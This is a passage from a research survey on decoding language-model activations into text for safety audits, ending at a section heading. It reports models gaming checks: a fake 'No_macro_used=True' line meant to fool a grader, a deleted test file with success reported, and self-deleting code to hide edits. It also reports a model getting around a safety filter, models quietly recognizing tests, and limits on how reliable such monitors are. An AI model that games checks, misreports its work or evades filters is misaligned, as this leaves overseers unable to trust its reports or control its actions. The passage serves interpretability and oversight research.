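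These percentages count positions in a conversation, while the oracle's 21% counts answers to a question, so they are not comparable. An auditor who did not know the word would see it in perhaps one description in five, often enough to notice. Describing just 5% of positions, chosen by their place in the conversation, revealed the word in 95.8% as many conversations as describing every position did. Describing a random 5% revealed it in only 59.4% as many.

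Lying was much harder to detect than a hidden word. Torrielli and colleagues also decoded conversations in which Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B either lied or answered honestly. An AI judge found signs of deception in the descriptions at 3.3% of positions in Gemma's lies and 4.5% in Llama's, compared with 0.4% and 0.6% outside the lies. The signal was real, but an auditor could read many descriptions of a lie without finding any sign of deception.

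### An auditing game with a hidden motive

Working out why a model behaves strangely is harder than finding a hidden word. To study this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to be misaligned. The model exploits the presumed weaknesses of reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters.

Researchers first trained the variant on invented documents about a study, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed 52 preferences shared by all reward models. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, to dangerous ones, such as a dislike of answers that recommend seeing a doctor. In a second stage, they trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why it did so.

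The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no knowledge of the game. Its tools varied between runs and included some combination of talking to the model, searching the model's training data, inspecting sparse autoencoder features and reading descriptions from a natural language autoencoder. To win, the auditor had to show in its final report that the model had knowledge of these biases as a documented phenomenon, rather than just list odd behaviours.

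Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor won 12% to 15% of the time with the natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it. In a typical win, the auditor asked the model for a recipe, got one with chocolate, decoded the activations across the reply and found descriptions that mentioned "known reward model biases". The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the idea that connected them.

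The improvement is large, but the auditor with the better tool still lost at least 85% of its games. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using a rubric that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had extended to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, because the older rubric undervalued it. Two of them checked the grading against 22 reports they had graded by hand. Evidence from the sparse autoencoder could also have received credit under the new rule, so the rule alone doesn't explain the difference.

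The tool was less useful when the auditor searched the right data. With all the training data available, the auditor tended to assume that the problem came from the second stage and searched there, and the tool's descriptions improved its win rate. With only the first-stage data, it often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost at once, and the descriptions gave no benefit. The descriptions didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the auditor found in any run. They mainly helped it connect a behaviour it had already seen with the motive behind it.

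Before the game, the researchers checked whether the verbalizer could reveal the motive. They gave the misaligned model nine prompts, including "What is your hidden goal?" and a request for an omelette recipe, and decoded the activation at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Some of the verbalizer's descriptions named the fictitious Oxford study, even when the prompt was a general question about the model's goals.

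The autoencoder's training text included none of the documents about that study. However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, which had been trained on them, so the name may have come from the verbalizer's own weights as well as from the activation. In the Taboo experiment, by contrast, the verbalizers' own weights contained no information about which word a model was hiding.

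The result also depended on the layer. The researchers used one just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Text from autoencoders trained on a layer two thirds of the way through, the usual depth for Claude models, often named specific habits but never mentioned reward models. Auditors of an unfamiliar model would not have had that earlier work to help them choose a layer.

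### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic has also used verbalizers to audit new models before release. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model, includes sections on unexpected language switching and misreported tool results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later described both investigations in more detail.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in another language to a prompt written entirely in English. In one case, a distressed user's message mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The decoded text referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

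They then decoded five such conversations, one each for Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the model wrote in it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to treat small cues as signs of the user's "real" native language.

This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the matching replies in the original language. They searched the data and found examples of this. This finding has the strongest support of any from the audits because the confirming evidence did not depend on the decoder.

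In another test, Opus 4.6 had to use a program to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the program to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could look like deliberate deception about the tool's output.

The decoded text suggested a less worrying explanation, that Opus had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where Opus misreported the result, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how features influence an output, confirmed that the model had computed the answer early and gave it more weight than the tool's result.

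**Recognizing a test.** Developers put models in simulated situations to see whether they would do something harmful. A model that recognizes the simulation may behave better than it would in real use. Some models write in their reasoning that they suspect a test, and developers have mostly relied on these remarks to detect such suspicions.

In one test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one run, the model declined to do so and wrote nothing about a test, but the text decoded from its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

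To measure how common this was, the researchers decoded 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each conversation. They counted a conversation as showing awareness of a test if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. An AI grader judged the descriptions and agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 of them.

| Conversations | Share with signs of test awareness in decoded text |
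|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's own use of its coding tool | 4% |
| Real conversations on Claude.ai | Under 1% |

The 4% comes from two of 50 conversations, both about designing evaluations. The researchers treated this as a rough error rate and looked for evaluations above 5%. Ten of the 16 exceeded that threshold, and in seven of these ten Opus never mentioned a test in writing.

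Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers tested whether the measure responded to changes that should affect it. Adding a vector associated with being tested raised the measured awareness, and subtracting the vector lowered it. In all eleven evaluations where they rewrote prompts to sound more like real requests, measured awareness fell or stayed the same, though several differences were too small to be reliable.

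These checks support comparisons between evaluations, but the percentages depend on the choice to decode 50 tokens. In the blackmail test, the decoded text indicated awareness of being tested less often than the model's own writing did, probably because 50 random tokens from a long reply often missed the relevant passage. Even descriptions of tokens right next to a written remark about testing did not mention it. The absence of such references in decoded text is therefore weak evidence that a model has not recognized a test.

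Some of the references may also reflect something weaker than awareness. One description for the coding benchmark was "Consistent with swebench task format". A model could recognize a familiar benchmark's format without concluding that its actions have no real consequences.

### The audit of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that the company chose not to release generally, largely because the model can find and exploit software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic gave access to a small number of organizations that maintain important software, for defensive cybersecurity only. Its formal safety policy did not require it to restrict access.

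The company considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far and worried mainly about what people could do with it. Its staff had been using an early version since February 24, after a 24-hour internal review. Although the model was judged too risky for the public, many people still let it write code and run commands.

For the audit, Anthropic trained a verbalizer from an earlier version of the model. Anthropic had previously called this kind of tool an "activation oracle", but it works differently from Karvonen and colleagues' oracles. The auditors mostly decoded conversations in which early versions of the model had already done something suspicious.

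During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros, which are small programs that automate steps. It used one anyway and put a false line with no function, `No_macro_used=True`, at the top of its script. The model's written output never mentioned anyone checking its work, but the decoded text described the line as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics" and included speculation about what a grader would check.

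**Deleted tests.** In another training task, the model had to make five failing software tests pass without changing any test files. Its solution broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The decoded descriptions for about 10% of the tokens referred to a grader, including one that described a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests".

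The instructions for the second task did mention a reward, so it is not surprising that the model represented one. A sparse autoencoder had a feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for thinking about a grader. Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbalizer because the references were so frequent, and suspected that its sparse autoencoder had not learned the relevant feature. The auditors did not test whether these thoughts about a grader affected the model's behavior in either case.

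In a real coding session at Anthropic, an early version of a model used self-deleting code to get around restrictions on which files it could edit. In a code comment, the model wrote that the deletion would keep later file comparisons clean, which was technically plausible. But the text decoded from its activations described a "cleanup to avoid detection", and features associated with concealment were active at the same time. Anthropic did not see this kind of cover-up in the final version.

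In one case, the verbalizer's output made the model's behavior look more innocent. A safety filter had blocked a risky setting in a script, and the model planned a way around the filter. Features for secrecy and breaking policy became active, but the decoded text suggested that the model considered its workaround legitimate. Anthropic interpreted the features as reflecting the act of getting around a check, which did not show that the model thought it was wrong.

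Anthropic also looked for unspoken awareness of being tested in simulated conversations with Mythos Preview. This time, the auditors decoded the activations at the colon after the word "Assistant" at the start of each reply, where the model often stores information about what it is going to write. They found awareness of a test in 7.6% of replies, and most of it was unspoken. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. Of about 2,700 replies from ordinary coding sessions at Anthropic, only seven showed signs of this awareness.

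In one conversation, a simulated user tried to buy weapons-grade uranium through the model. The model refused and wrote about the danger of nuclear proliferation as if the request were real, while the decoded text described a safety evaluation. A linear probe for test awareness also flagged this conversation, but across all the conversations the probe and the verbalizer agreed only weakly. Anthropic described the probe as noisy. Without a known right answer, though, it is hard to tell which tool was wrong when they disagreed.

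A separate experiment suggests that this kind of awareness can affect behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed three directions associated with tests and monitoring in an early version of the model, misaligned behaviour increased moderately. The largest increase was in helping users with harmful requests. The researchers had found these directions by comparing pairs of prompts, so the result does not confirm any particular description from the verbalizer.

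### How much the studied models had to write

None of these cases is an example of internals-only study, because researchers let every studied model write freely. The findings differ, though, in how much they depended on that writing:

| Finding | Where the decoded activations came from |
|---|---|
| Secret words, in the identical-text comparison | Prompts written by researchers |
| The fictitious Oxford study, in the nine-prompt check | The point just before the model's reply |
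| Opus 4.6's awareness of tests | The model's own replies |
| Mythos Preview's awareness of tests | The start of each reply, often after earlier replies in the same conversation |
| Mythos Preview's thoughts about a grader | Code and actions that the model had produced |

For the first two, researchers could have collected the activations without sampling any text from the studied model. In both, training had put something into the model, and a direct question was enough to bring it into the activations. The token that begins the assistant's turn was especially informative for the Taboo oracle and in the auditing game, and a model processes that token before it writes anything.

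The findings about Mythos Preview's misconduct required the model to act first. It had to write a script before anyone could decode its false label, and delete a file before anyone could decode its apparent worry about the deletion. Someone else's script with the same false label might be a poor substitute.

The auditors also used text from the studied models to decide what to investigate. They looked into language switching because Opus 4.6 had replied in Russian, and into the rigged calculation because it had reported a different number from the one the tool returned. With no replies to read, they would have had to choose which activations to decode without knowing that either problem existed.

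## How much of the decoded text comes from the activation

Most decoded sentences, unlike the secret words in the Taboo experiments, come with no answer key. Suppose the studied model reads "My name is Marco Rossi", and a decoder that receives one of its activations writes that Marco lives in Italy. The claim could have come from any of four sources:

- The activation: the studied model learned in training where this Marco lives, and recalled it while reading.
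- The input text: by text inversion, the decoder recovered the name from the activation and made the obvious guess.
- The decoder's own knowledge: the decoder learned about this Marco in its own training.
- Invention: the claim is a confabulation, which nothing in the activation or in either model's training supports.

A researcher learns something about the studied model from a decoded fact only if that model itself recalled or computed the fact. Any of the four sources can produce the same sentence, so researchers have designed tests that remove or alter one source at a time.

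### Questions a model can answer without the activation

One way to test a decoder is to compare it with a model that doesn't receive the activation. Li and colleagues did this for the six kinds of fact on which they had tested Patchscopes, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. They gave a model the original text and the question but no activations, and compared its answers with those of decoders built from the same model, which were given the activations but not the text.

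| Average accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text and question, no activations | 64% | 68% |
| LatentQA decoder | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |

Neither decoder beat the plain model on average. For Llama, the LatentQA decoder was significantly better on questions about athletes' sports and positions and significantly worse on questions about foods. A good score on these questions shows that the activation still contains the name of the country or athlete, but not that the studied model had recalled the currency or sport, because the decoder can recall those itself once it has the name.

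Li and colleagues also tested whether text inversion alone could produce such scores. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at layer 15. They then gave the reconstructed text, without any activations, to an ordinary copy of Llama. When the reconstruction used the activations of every token, Llama did at least as well as the LatentQA decoder on four of the six tasks and worse on the two about athletes. Reconstructions from a single activation were much less exact. The experiment shows that a decoder could get its answers by text inversion, but it doesn't show that any decoder actually works this way.

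### When the decoder and the studied model know different things

Li and colleagues made a dataset of invented people, PersonaQA, to separate what the studied model knows from what the decoder knows. Each person has a country and a favorite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of Llama on biographies of these people and interviews with them, and used it as the studied model. The decoder wasn't trained on these texts, so it could answer questions about the people correctly only by guessing or by using the activation.

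The dataset has three versions. In one, the attributes fit what a person might guess from the name. In another, Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes among the people. In the last, the people and the attributes are both pure fantasy. The results for the person's country were:

| Version | Llama without activations | LatentQA decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the name | 36% | 72% |
| Shuffled attributes | 2% | 3% |
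| Fantasy | 0% | 0% |

The 72% is weak evidence that the decoder could read what the studied model had learned, because accuracy fell to 3% once the attributes no longer fit the names. For the shuffled people, the decoder's answers matched the original attributes better than the ones the studied model had actually learned, so it was mostly guessing from the name. On the fantasy version, the LatentQA decoder and Patchscopes both scored 0% on all six attributes, although Li and colleagues had confirmed that the studied model had learned them.

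They then reversed the arrangement and trained only the decoder on facts about fantasy people. The studied model had not been trained on these people, so its activations could not contain their attributes. The LatentQA decoder still averaged 27% across the six attributes, and Patchscopes averaged 37%. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. But the decoders did no better when both models had been trained on the facts, averaging 24% and 35%.

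In self-decoding, the studied model and the decoder usually share almost all their knowledge, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the studied model recalled the fact while reading or the decoder recalled it while writing. This matters to anyone who wants to know what the studied model was thinking about, not just what it could have known.

These experiments used models with 8 billion parameters and decoders with little or no training. Decoders with more varied training do get some of this information from the activation. Activation Oracles did so in a similar test with invented people, and verbalizers did so with the Taboo models.

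A decoder that is good at guessing can also seem to be good at reading activations. *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?* (Bai, June 2026) tested whether decoders could answer questions about a story before the studied model wrote it, such as what the characters would be called or whether a lighthouse would be old. With Qwen2.5-7B, a decoder trained for this task did about as well as the same model trained to predict its own stories without injected activations. Even an untrained decoder got a fair number of answers right, perhaps because many details of a story about a lighthouse keeper are easy to guess.

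The decoder's prompt can affect the answer too. Bai trained an oracle on a narrow set of tasks and asked it how likely a conversation was to be a test. Its answer included the claim that "the structured format and specific layer mention suggest a controlled environment". Those features came from the oracle's own prompt, which contained a layer number and placeholder tokens, not from the conversation. The released oracles, which had more varied training, did not make this mistake. An auditor who saw only the first oracle's conclusion could have taken it as evidence that the studied model suspected a test.

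### Descriptions of reasoning that may not have happened

Invented details are especially hard to detect when a decoder describes a process, such as how a model worked out an answer. Researchers tested this on competition mathematics problems, about 600 from American middle schools and 300 from Hungarian high schools. The models had to answer immediately, so any reasoning had to happen inside the network. Released verbalizers then described the activation at the last token before the answer.

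Gemma-3-27B solved 45 of the 123 easiest problems. Before these correct answers, 84% of the descriptions mentioned the right number, but only 42% singled it out from the other numbers. Only 16% contained anything like a chain of reasoning. Before wrong answers, 47% of the descriptions mentioned the number Gemma was about to give, and none singled it out. Llama-3.3-70B gave similar results, and Qwen2.5-7B did much worse.

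A verbalizer could produce the same pattern by recovering the problem from the activation and making up a solution, because it is easier to make up reasoning for a correct answer than for a wrong one. To test how well invented text would score, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write fake descriptions from the problem statements, with ten real descriptions as examples. The reconstructor rebuilt the activation as well from the best of ten fakes as from the real description, but it usually did worse with a single fake.

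An Activation Oracle for Qwen3-8B provided more direct evidence that decoded text can be invented. When given Qwen's activations on the problem text, it wrote convincing solutions that led to the right answer, and it did so about as often when Qwen itself got the problem badly wrong. The oracle was apparently solving the problem itself, though its text read like a report of how Qwen had solved it.

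The reconstructions were also too coarse to show whether a description captured the details of a calculation. The researchers varied the price in one problem about how many cans of soup a dollar would buy. For all three models, using the average activation across these versions gave a smaller error than the autoencoder's reconstruction. Gemma's reconstructions still reflected the price to some extent.

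These results don't prove that the verbalizers invented all the reasoning in their descriptions. The models may have done little reasoning that a description could include. Most of the problems were too hard for them, and Gemma solved only 15% of the full set. The verbalizers also read activations from a layer about two thirds of the way through the network, where a model may not yet have computed an answer.

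### Which claims are more likely to be true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for patterns in the false claims made by their verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6. They ran the verbalizer on ordinary documents, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims that a reader could check against the document and judge whether each was true and how specific it was.

Broad claims in the decoded descriptions were true more often than specific ones. For a text about Korean historical records, a claim that it concerned the Joseon dynasty was more reliable than a claim that it mentioned a particular king or contained a particular quotation. Most false claims were related to the subject. For example, one description mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle of the dynasty that did not appear in the original text.

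Claims that recurred across descriptions were also more likely to be true. The researchers decoded the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token appeared in the descriptions of the earlier ones. However, the same verbalizer writes all these descriptions, and neighboring activations contain much of the same information, so it could also repeat a mistake. An auditor therefore can't treat matching descriptions as independent evidence.

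A third clue is that deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstructor's output more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting those related to the text did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. These differences held on average but were too noisy to use for judging individual claims. The share of false claims also stayed roughly level during training, while the reconstructions improved.

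All of these claims were about the input text, so anyone can check them against it. Auditors care most about claims about what the model thinks or intends, which can't be checked this way. The same patterns may hold for those claims, but this experiment could not test that.

Claims about what a model will do next are easier to check, because researchers can compare them with what it does. Bai used the released verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B to decode every token of prompts such as "Write a short story about a lighthouse keeper". An AI judge then extracted the predictions from the descriptions, leaving out any that merely restated the prompt. What Qwen went on to write was consistent with 60.8% of the predictions. The result shows that the descriptions contain some useful information about what comes next, even though nobody trained the verbalizer to predict behavior. But an auditor who trusted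 every prediction would have been wrong about 39.2% of them.

### Why a good reconstruction does not make a description true

A natural language autoencoder's reconstructor must rebuild each activation from its description, but this check on the descriptions can fail. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* showed that an autoencoder that started from false summaries reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Kevin Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a person who reads the descriptions will learn the truth.

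The proof changes what the words mean while leaving the reconstruction alone. Let σ be a relabelling, a rule that turns each possible text into a different text (or leaves it as it is) and that can always be reversed. For example, σ could exchange "honest" and "deceptive" wherever they occur. Take any verbalizer AV and reconstructor AR, and alter them as follows:

1. The new verbalizer writes what the old one would have written, then applies σ.
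2. The new reconstructor reverses σ, then reads the result as the old one would have.

The two changes cancel:

$$(\mathrm{AR} \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ \mathrm{AV}) = \mathrm{AR} \circ (\sigma^{-1} \circ \sigma) \circ \mathrm{AV} = \mathrm{AR} \circ \mathrm{AV}$$

The new pair therefore rebuilds every activation exactly as the old pair did, so no score based on the reconstructions can distinguish the two pairs. But someone who reads the descriptions as ordinary English will now find "deceptive" where the old verbalizer wrote "honest".

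The proof shows only that this can happen. In practice, the warm start and the KL penalty keep the verbalizer's words close to their usual meanings. Denamganaï also acknowledges that, among autoencoders people actually train, better reconstruction may go along with more informative text. But something other than the reconstruction score must keep the words tied to their meanings, so the quality of the warm-start summaries, which Claude wrote without seeing any activations, matters more than it might seem.

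A separate experiment measured how much the score depends on individual claims. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, took descriptions from the released verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B and changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative. If $z$ is the original description, $z_{\neg c}$ is the version with claim $c$ changed, and $\tilde{r}$ is the reconstruction score, the effect of the change is

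$$\Delta\tilde{r}(c) = \tilde{r}(z) - \tilde{r}(z_{\neg c}).$$

The score is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect reconstruction, and the original descriptions scored 0.84. Of the changes made to 1,517 specific claims, only 2.1% lowered the score by more than 0.05. With stricter and looser thresholds, the share ranged from 1.6% to 4.2%. Paraphrasing a description had little effect on the score, but masking its content words lowered it sharply. The score seems to depend on the general subject of the text and very little on particular facts.

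The 2% is a lower bound, because the method misses many claims that matter. In a control test, the reconstruction score identified a topic that the activation did contain only 28% of the time. Dingeto puts more weight on a comparison that used linear probes. After adjustment for chance, probes recovered specific facts from the activation about 6% of the time and the general subject about 18% of the time. Many of the facts were apparently missing from the activation, or at least not readable by a linear probe, so the verbalizer may have had to guess them.

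Dingeto also trained small models on stories and marketplace scenes built from templates, to know exactly which facts each activation contained. The verbalizers gave a confident answer for every fact, even those that came later in the text than the activation, which the model had not yet processed. Their answers for those facts were right no more often than chance. The verbalizers also failed to report facts that were present. In the marketplace scenes, probes recovered some facts 55% to 72% of the time, but the verbalizers gave them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time.

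### Telling a true account from a slightly false one

An auditor who uses a description usually has to choose between several possible accounts of what the model is doing. Denamganaï built a test of this choice from 96 conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts of different aspects, such as the topic or what the user had asked for. It then wrote up to eight rival versions of each account by changing one or two claims. For example, one true account referred to a "reality-shifting adventure" and a rival referred to a "time-traveling" one.

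A second language model acted as the auditor. It read the verbalizer's description of one activation from near the end of the conversation and chose the account that fitted best. Some rivals might stand out because of awkward wording, so Denamganaï repeated the test with a description from the wrong conversation. If $A$ is the auditor's score with the right description and $A_0$ is its score with the wrong one, the gain from the description is

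$$\frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

For Qwen, the score was 0.615 with the right description and 0.563 with a wrong one, so the right description closed 12% of the gap between 0.563 and a perfect score. For Gemma, it closed about 25%. Auditors that read the conversation itself closed between 92% and 100%, partly because Denamganaï had kept only rivals that another model could reject by reading the conversation.

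The descriptions were much more useful when the wrong options were true accounts of other conversations, and the gain for Qwen rose to 73%. The auditor could usually tell which conversation a description belonged to, but not which of several similar accounts of that conversation was true. An Activation Oracle for Gemma did no better on this harder choice, with a gain of 19%. Denamganaï had asked it only to "Describe this text", and a more specific question might have produced a more useful answer.

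Some of the lost detail may have been missing from the activation before the verbalizer decoded it. A single activation from near the end of a conversation need not contain everything that came before, and a linear probe on Qwen's activations gained only 17%. Denamganaï's other experiment is more informative here because it concerns a fact that the activation did contain.

**The descriptions left out a hint.** Denamganaï asked the same two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint favoring one option, such as a professor's opinion or code from a hidden grader. If the model switched to the suggested option, the hint had caused its answer. For comparison, Denamganaï also gave hints for the option that the model already preferred. In both cases, the transcript contains a hint for one option, followed by that option as the answer, so a reader needs to see the model's answer without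 the hint to tell the two cases apart.

A linear probe on the activation just before the answer could often distinguish cases where the hint had changed the answer from cases where it had not. Given one example of each, it ranked them correctly 73% and 72% of the time on two question sets for Qwen, and 87% and 76% for Gemma, compared with 50% for guessing. It also reached 84% for Qwen on a subset of questions where detecting that the hint favored a wrong option could not help. This check was needed because hints that changed the answer favored a wrong option more often.

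None of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the moment of answering. Methods that used the descriptions to decide whether the hint had mattered gained at most 8%. Denamganaï decoded only one position in each prompt, so descriptions of other tokens might have mentioned the hint. The result still shows that an activation can contain a safety-relevant fact that the verbalizer omits.

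Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test with Qwen3-8B, in which a black square marked the right option in 30 questions and then marked a wrong one. They suspect that their verbalizers stopped improving on this test because activations contain little information about what a model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï's probe results suggest a different explanation, at least for that task, because the activations contained the information but the descriptions omitted it.

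### When descriptions were more useful than the text

Bazzani and Mossing also found that Qwen3-8B identified traits such as a writer's age or native language more accurately from descriptions of a few activations than from the text itself. This result is harder to explain as text inversion, because descriptions that only repeated parts of the text should not have been more useful than the whole text.

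This may seem to conflict with another of Denamganaï's proofs, which limits what a description can contain. Let $Y$ be a fact that the text settles, $T$ the text, $h$ the activation and $Z$ the description. Then

$$I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;h) \le I(Y;T),$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The studied model computes the activation from the text, and the verbalizer writes the description from the activation, so neither step can add information about $Y$. A similar argument applies to a writer's age or native language, because the model's only evidence of these traits is the text.

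This is consistent with the limit, which concerns how much information is available, not how easily a reader can use it. Signs of a writer's native language are scattered across many small choices of words and grammar. Qwen may combine them internally to predict the next word, even though it identifies the language poorly when asked. A description of the activation can state the language outright. Opus 4.8, a more capable reader, identified it from the text alone, as the limit would suggest.

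This is some of the best evidence that descriptions can do more than summarize a passage, but it is not conclusive. Training had also given the verbalizer practice at describing texts, which the ordinary chatbot lacked, and this could explain part of the difference.

The limit doesn't apply to facts about the studied model itself. An activation depends on the model's weights as well as on the text, so it can reveal a secret the model learned in fine-tuning that appears nowhere in the conversation. Decoding is therefore most useful for finding these facts, if the decoder reports them.

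### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the problem is that a description can contain enough information to reconstruct an activation without stating what the activation does in the model's computation. The description only has to distinguish that activation from others. Similarly, a library's shelf mark is enough to find a book but gives little information about its plot. Denamganaï's results fit this argument well, since the descriptions were good at identifying a conversation but poor at separating true accounts of it from false ones.

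Šekrst and Geld compare this with an earlier experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found that a feature for Texas was active before it answered "Austin". When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which it probably would not have done if their explanation had been wrong. This check was separate from the explanation, whereas an autoencoder's score depends on a reconstructor that was trained together with the verbalizer.

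The Dallas experiment's method had its own weakness, as Šekrst and Geld acknowledge, because the features came from a substitute network trained to imitate the original. It also took a lot of work for a single prompt. Natural language autoencoders are attractive partly because they avoid that work, but the argument is that they also avoid the test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues independently tested their most important findings, for example by searching the training data and by editing the descriptions of a rhyme and a reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the reward experiment shows a causal link between the activation and the model's choice, but they question whether it shows a belief. Changing "reward" to "penalty" adds a vector that contains the new information, and the model may respond as it would if told in a prompt that even numbers bring a penalty.

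They make the same objection to a measure of the model's awareness of being tested. The measure rose and fell as expected when researchers steered the model or made prompts more realistic, which shows that something in the activations distinguishes tests from real use. But the measure would have changed in the same way if the activations represented only an artificial style or a familiar benchmark format. To separate a belief from a reaction to style, researchers would need prompts that look equally artificial but leave the model with different beliefs about whether it is being tested. They would also need a way to establish those beliefs without the decoder.

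## Whether the studied model is generating text again

Suppose a developer decides that a dangerous model must not write any text. Researchers run the model on a passage, save one activation and give it to a fine-tuned copy of the model, which writes a paragraph about the activation. The original model has written nothing, but the copy's weights are only slightly different. Whether this breaks the rule depends on what the developer meant the rule to cover.

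### Three readings of the rule

The developer could have meant any of the following:

- A *no-replies* rule forbids sampling from the studied model on its own context, such as a conversation or a task.
- A *no-shared-weights* rule forbids sampling from any network built from the studied model's weights, whatever its prompt or extra training.
- A *no-descriptions* rule forbids any language model, even an unrelated one, from writing free text about the studied model's internals.

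Internals-only study is meant to block all free text generated with the studied model's weights, so it matches the no-shared-weights rule. The table applies each rule to using a finished tool and leaves out any text that researchers needed to train it.

| Method | No replies | No shared weights | No descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Logit lens | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
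| Labelled autoencoder features | Allowed | Allowed, unless the studied model writes the labels | Allowed only if people write the labels |
| SelfIE | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Patchscopes within one model | Allowed | Forbidden if it samples tokens | Forbidden if it samples tokens |
| Patchscopes across two models | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden if it samples tokens |
| LatentQA | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
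| Activation Oracle | Allowed | Forbidden, but unclear for fine-tuned versions | Forbidden |
| Natural language autoencoder | Allowed | Forbidden, but unclear if built from an earlier version | Forbidden |

With most of the decoders in this table, the studied model is generating text again. Anthropic describes the core idea of its autoencoder as training Claude "to explain its own activations". The decoder is a copy of the studied model with a different prompt and some extra training, but its weights are largely the same. Only the no-replies rule allows this, and that rule also allows every other method.

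The logit lens passes all three tests even though it uses the studied model's own output matrix, because nobody samples a token. Labelled features are a less obvious case. The labels exist in advance, and the activation under study only determines which ones appear. A rule against descriptions would forbid labels written by a language model, even though the studied model cannot use them to compose a sentence.

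It is also unclear what counts as the studied model's weights. Karvonen and colleagues built each oracle from an original chat model and then used it, without retraining, on fine-tuned versions of that model. The oracle therefore lacks anything dangerous that the fine-tuning added, but has anything dangerous that the original model had already learned, such as knowledge of weapons. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead built the verbalizer for their auditing game from the misaligned model itself, as they would when auditing a model in production.

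### Text the model was about to write

The no-replies rule prevents the studied model from writing an answer. But an activation already contains some information about what the model would write next, and a decoder can turn that into text.

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested how far ahead this information reaches in GPT-J. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The activation at "in" should help predict "New", the next token. The paper tested whether the same activation also contains information about "York" and "City".

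Their best method was similar to a Patchscope. They placed the activation at the end of a second prompt and let GPT-J continue. Instead of words, the prompt consisted of ten vectors trained to bring out information about later tokens. With activations from the middle layers, the method matched GPT-J's own prediction of the second token ahead more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a simple model that used only the preceding token.

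Ordinary prompts such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about" were much less accurate, at 0% to 22% depending on the type of token, at the layer where the trained prompt did best. The trained prompt's accuracy rose with the model's confidence, from 26% in the least confident group to 95% in the most confident. For names that span several tokens, the trained prompt matched the second, third and fourth tokens 44%, 42% and 37% of the time.

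These figures overstate what someone could decode from an activation alone. Pal and colleagues used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and they supplied the tokens between the activation and the token they wanted to predict.

Later researchers have tried to predict text further ahead. *ParaScopes* (2025) uses activations to decode the next paragraph or section. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) tested whether activations from four models could predict events in a story. For the next event, predictions from activations were better than those from the two main text-based predictors in every model, by 0.04 to 0.09 on a precision score that runs from 0 to 1. The advantage was concentrated at that event. The study shows that a simple predictor finds this information more easily in the activations than in the text, but not that the text lacks it.

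Part of an unwritten reply can therefore reach a reader even under a no-replies rule. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles to predict the 1 to 20 tokens that follow an activation, so a researcher could ask an oracle to continue the studied model's text. The evidence suggests that a decoder could recover a phrase or the general direction of the next passage, but not a complete answer. The decoder could still write a complete answer by making up the rest, and in self-decoding it would do so with largely the same weights as the studied model.

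### What a decoder loses and what it keeps

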